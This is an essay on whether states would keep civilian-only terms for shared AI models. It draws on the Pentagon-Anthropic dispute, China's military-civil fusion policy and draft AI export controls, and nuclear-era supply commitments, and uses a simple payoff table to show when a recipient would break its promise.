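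In mid-October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They complained that "the designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The request was still pending in mid-November, and the court is not known to have ruled on it by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

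The Pentagon is not known to have broken Anthropic's terms. It refused them openly, found other suppliers and penalised the company. Open refusal is better than secret cheating, but it suggests that armed forces don't willingly accept a private supplier's limits on a tool they might need in combat. Both sides had reasonable concerns, since a commander can't plan around a model that may refuse an order, and a developer that doubts its model's reliability has reason not to let it choose targets. A foreign government would have more reason than the Pentagon to distrust an American supplier, because it couldn't sue the company in its own courts or order it to cooperate.

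Other American companies have relaxed their limits. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT on Llama, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use its models. The licence had banned military use by anyone, but Meta now exempted the United States and, soon afterwards, some of its allies. Meta could defend the change as loyalty, but it could less easily present the ban as a principle about what the model should be used for.

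### Military-civil fusion and China's own controls

China's policy suggests it may not keep to civilian-only terms. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, the armed forces and civilian industry are meant to share technology, staff and facilities. Since 2017, Xi has chaired the central commission that directs the strategy, and a national AI plan published that year applied it to AI. A 2017 law also requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.

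CSET's data suggest that the PLA publishes tenders and private firms compete for small contracts, whereas some American officials describe the policy as though every Chinese company automatically passed its technology to the PLA. A company might therefore be able to stay out of defence work if it preferred to. But a company that promised a foreign supplier to keep the supplier's model away from the PLA would be promising to act against national policy, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to enforce that promise against the state. Beijing itself would have to make the commitment and overrule its own policy for that technology. It could probably do that more easily for one building or one list of hospitals than for its whole software industry.

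Beijing has begun to set conditions on its own exports of AI. Of the 40 technologies in its draft of 16 October 2026, 14 would face an outright export ban and 26 would need a licence, according to ChinaTalk. A model would need a licence if it passed any one of three thresholds:

- more than 10²⁶ operations of training, which no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached
- at least two trillion weights, which four Chinese models had
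- a place in the world's top ten on some public ranking

Exporters who register a transfer, as they already must, have to name the recipient, the user and the end use.

Chinese officials will therefore face some of the same problems as American ones. They can ask a foreign customer to state a civilian purpose, but an open-weight release has no particular customer, and the draft does not cover technology that is already public. China would benefit from an agreed way of confirming end use, which could give the two governments a common interest. The draft also shows that Beijing regards a frontier model as worth protecting from foreign armed forces, so it probably believes its own forces would gain something from an American one.

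### When the gain grows

India signed its agreements in the 1950s, when it had little nuclear industry. By 1974 it could extract plutonium and build an explosive device, so it had much more to gain by breaking the same promise. This is a commitment problem. A state may sincerely accept a limit when it has little to gain by breaking it, but no higher authority can enforce the limit, so neither side can be sure the state will still respect it when the gain is large.

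In a simple illustration, the recipient of shared AI compares the value of military use, M, with its expected loss from breaking the terms, d × (V + P). Here d is the chance that the supplier detects the breach, V is the value of the supply the recipient would lose, and P is any further penalty. If d is 50%, V is 20 and P is 5, the expected loss is 12.5.

| Situation | M | Expected loss | Does it keep the promise? |
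|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Two years later, with M doubling every year | 20 | 12.5 | No |
| Two years later, with V doubling too | 20 | 42.5 | Yes |
| At the start, but another supplier could replace 80% of V | 5 | 4.5 | No |

Commerce followed up 6% of licences with a visit. If the chance of being caught were also 6%, the expected loss at the start would be 1.5, and the recipient would break the terms immediately. The comparison leaves out reputation, the risk of a crisis and the possibility that officials keep their word. It probably overstates how likely states are to break their terms, since many governments kept their nuclear promises even when they had a fair chance of getting away with cheating.

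A promise about AI could come under strain sooner than India's did. India tested a nuclear device 14 years after the CIRUS reactor started, whereas a model's cyber ability may double in months. Each new version the supplier provides makes military use more tempting. It also adds civilian value, as in the third row, which gives the recipient more reason to keep the promise as long as the supplier continues to provide new versions. That reason is weaker if the recipient already has the weights, because it can then lose only the versions it hasn't received yet.

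The supplier has a commitment problem too. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader would like to stop sharing technology once it is far ahead, and a real supplier's government may also press it to cut off access. The US Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Foreign users could not have planned for either date. A recipient that expects to lose its supply anyway has less reason to keep its promise of civilian-only use.

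### Supply, reciprocity and penalties

Continuing supply has the best record of the remedies. In the 1970s several governments, including South Korea's and Taiwan's, tried to import technology for extracting plutonium. The United States was able to block the sales or add safeguards, partly because these governments needed American reactors and fuel. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan got nuclear weapons, but both also depended on American military protection, which China does not.

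The threat to end supply is also weak if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The Soviet Union replaced Canada as India's supplier, and eight companies replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. An American cut-off would hurt China only to the extent that American models are better than Chinese ones, and on most tests they are a few months ahead. A wider lead would make the threat more effective, but it would also make the shared model more useful to the PLA.

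Reciprocal terms would put the same limit on both sides, which the NPT never did. The five states it allowed to keep nuclear weapons promised only to work towards disarmament, without a date, and all five still have them. Civilian-only terms for AI would be similarly unequal. The Pentagon insists on all lawful uses of the models that China would have to keep away from its own forces, and it is unlikely to give up those uses in exchange. Both governments might make a narrower promise not to use any model, shared or not, to attack hospitals or power grids. Each would have a reason to comply so that the other did, but compliance would be hard to verify, since attackers usually try to hide who they are.

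Penalties work better against companies than against governments. Silicon Graphics had to answer to an American court, and a Chinese company with customers abroad can lose them. India lost Canadian nuclear cooperation for decades but got it back once the United States wanted India as a partner. A 1978 American law required recipients of nuclear exports to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, but the United States later exempted India. A government that expects to become important enough to get its own exemption can wait for one, and China might do so.

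The United States has also already imposed many of the penalties it could threaten China with, such as restrictions on advanced chips and on renting them abroad. It could instead offer to relax some of these restrictions gradually and restore them if China broke its promise. That would give China something to lose, but China would keep the chips it had received in the meantime.
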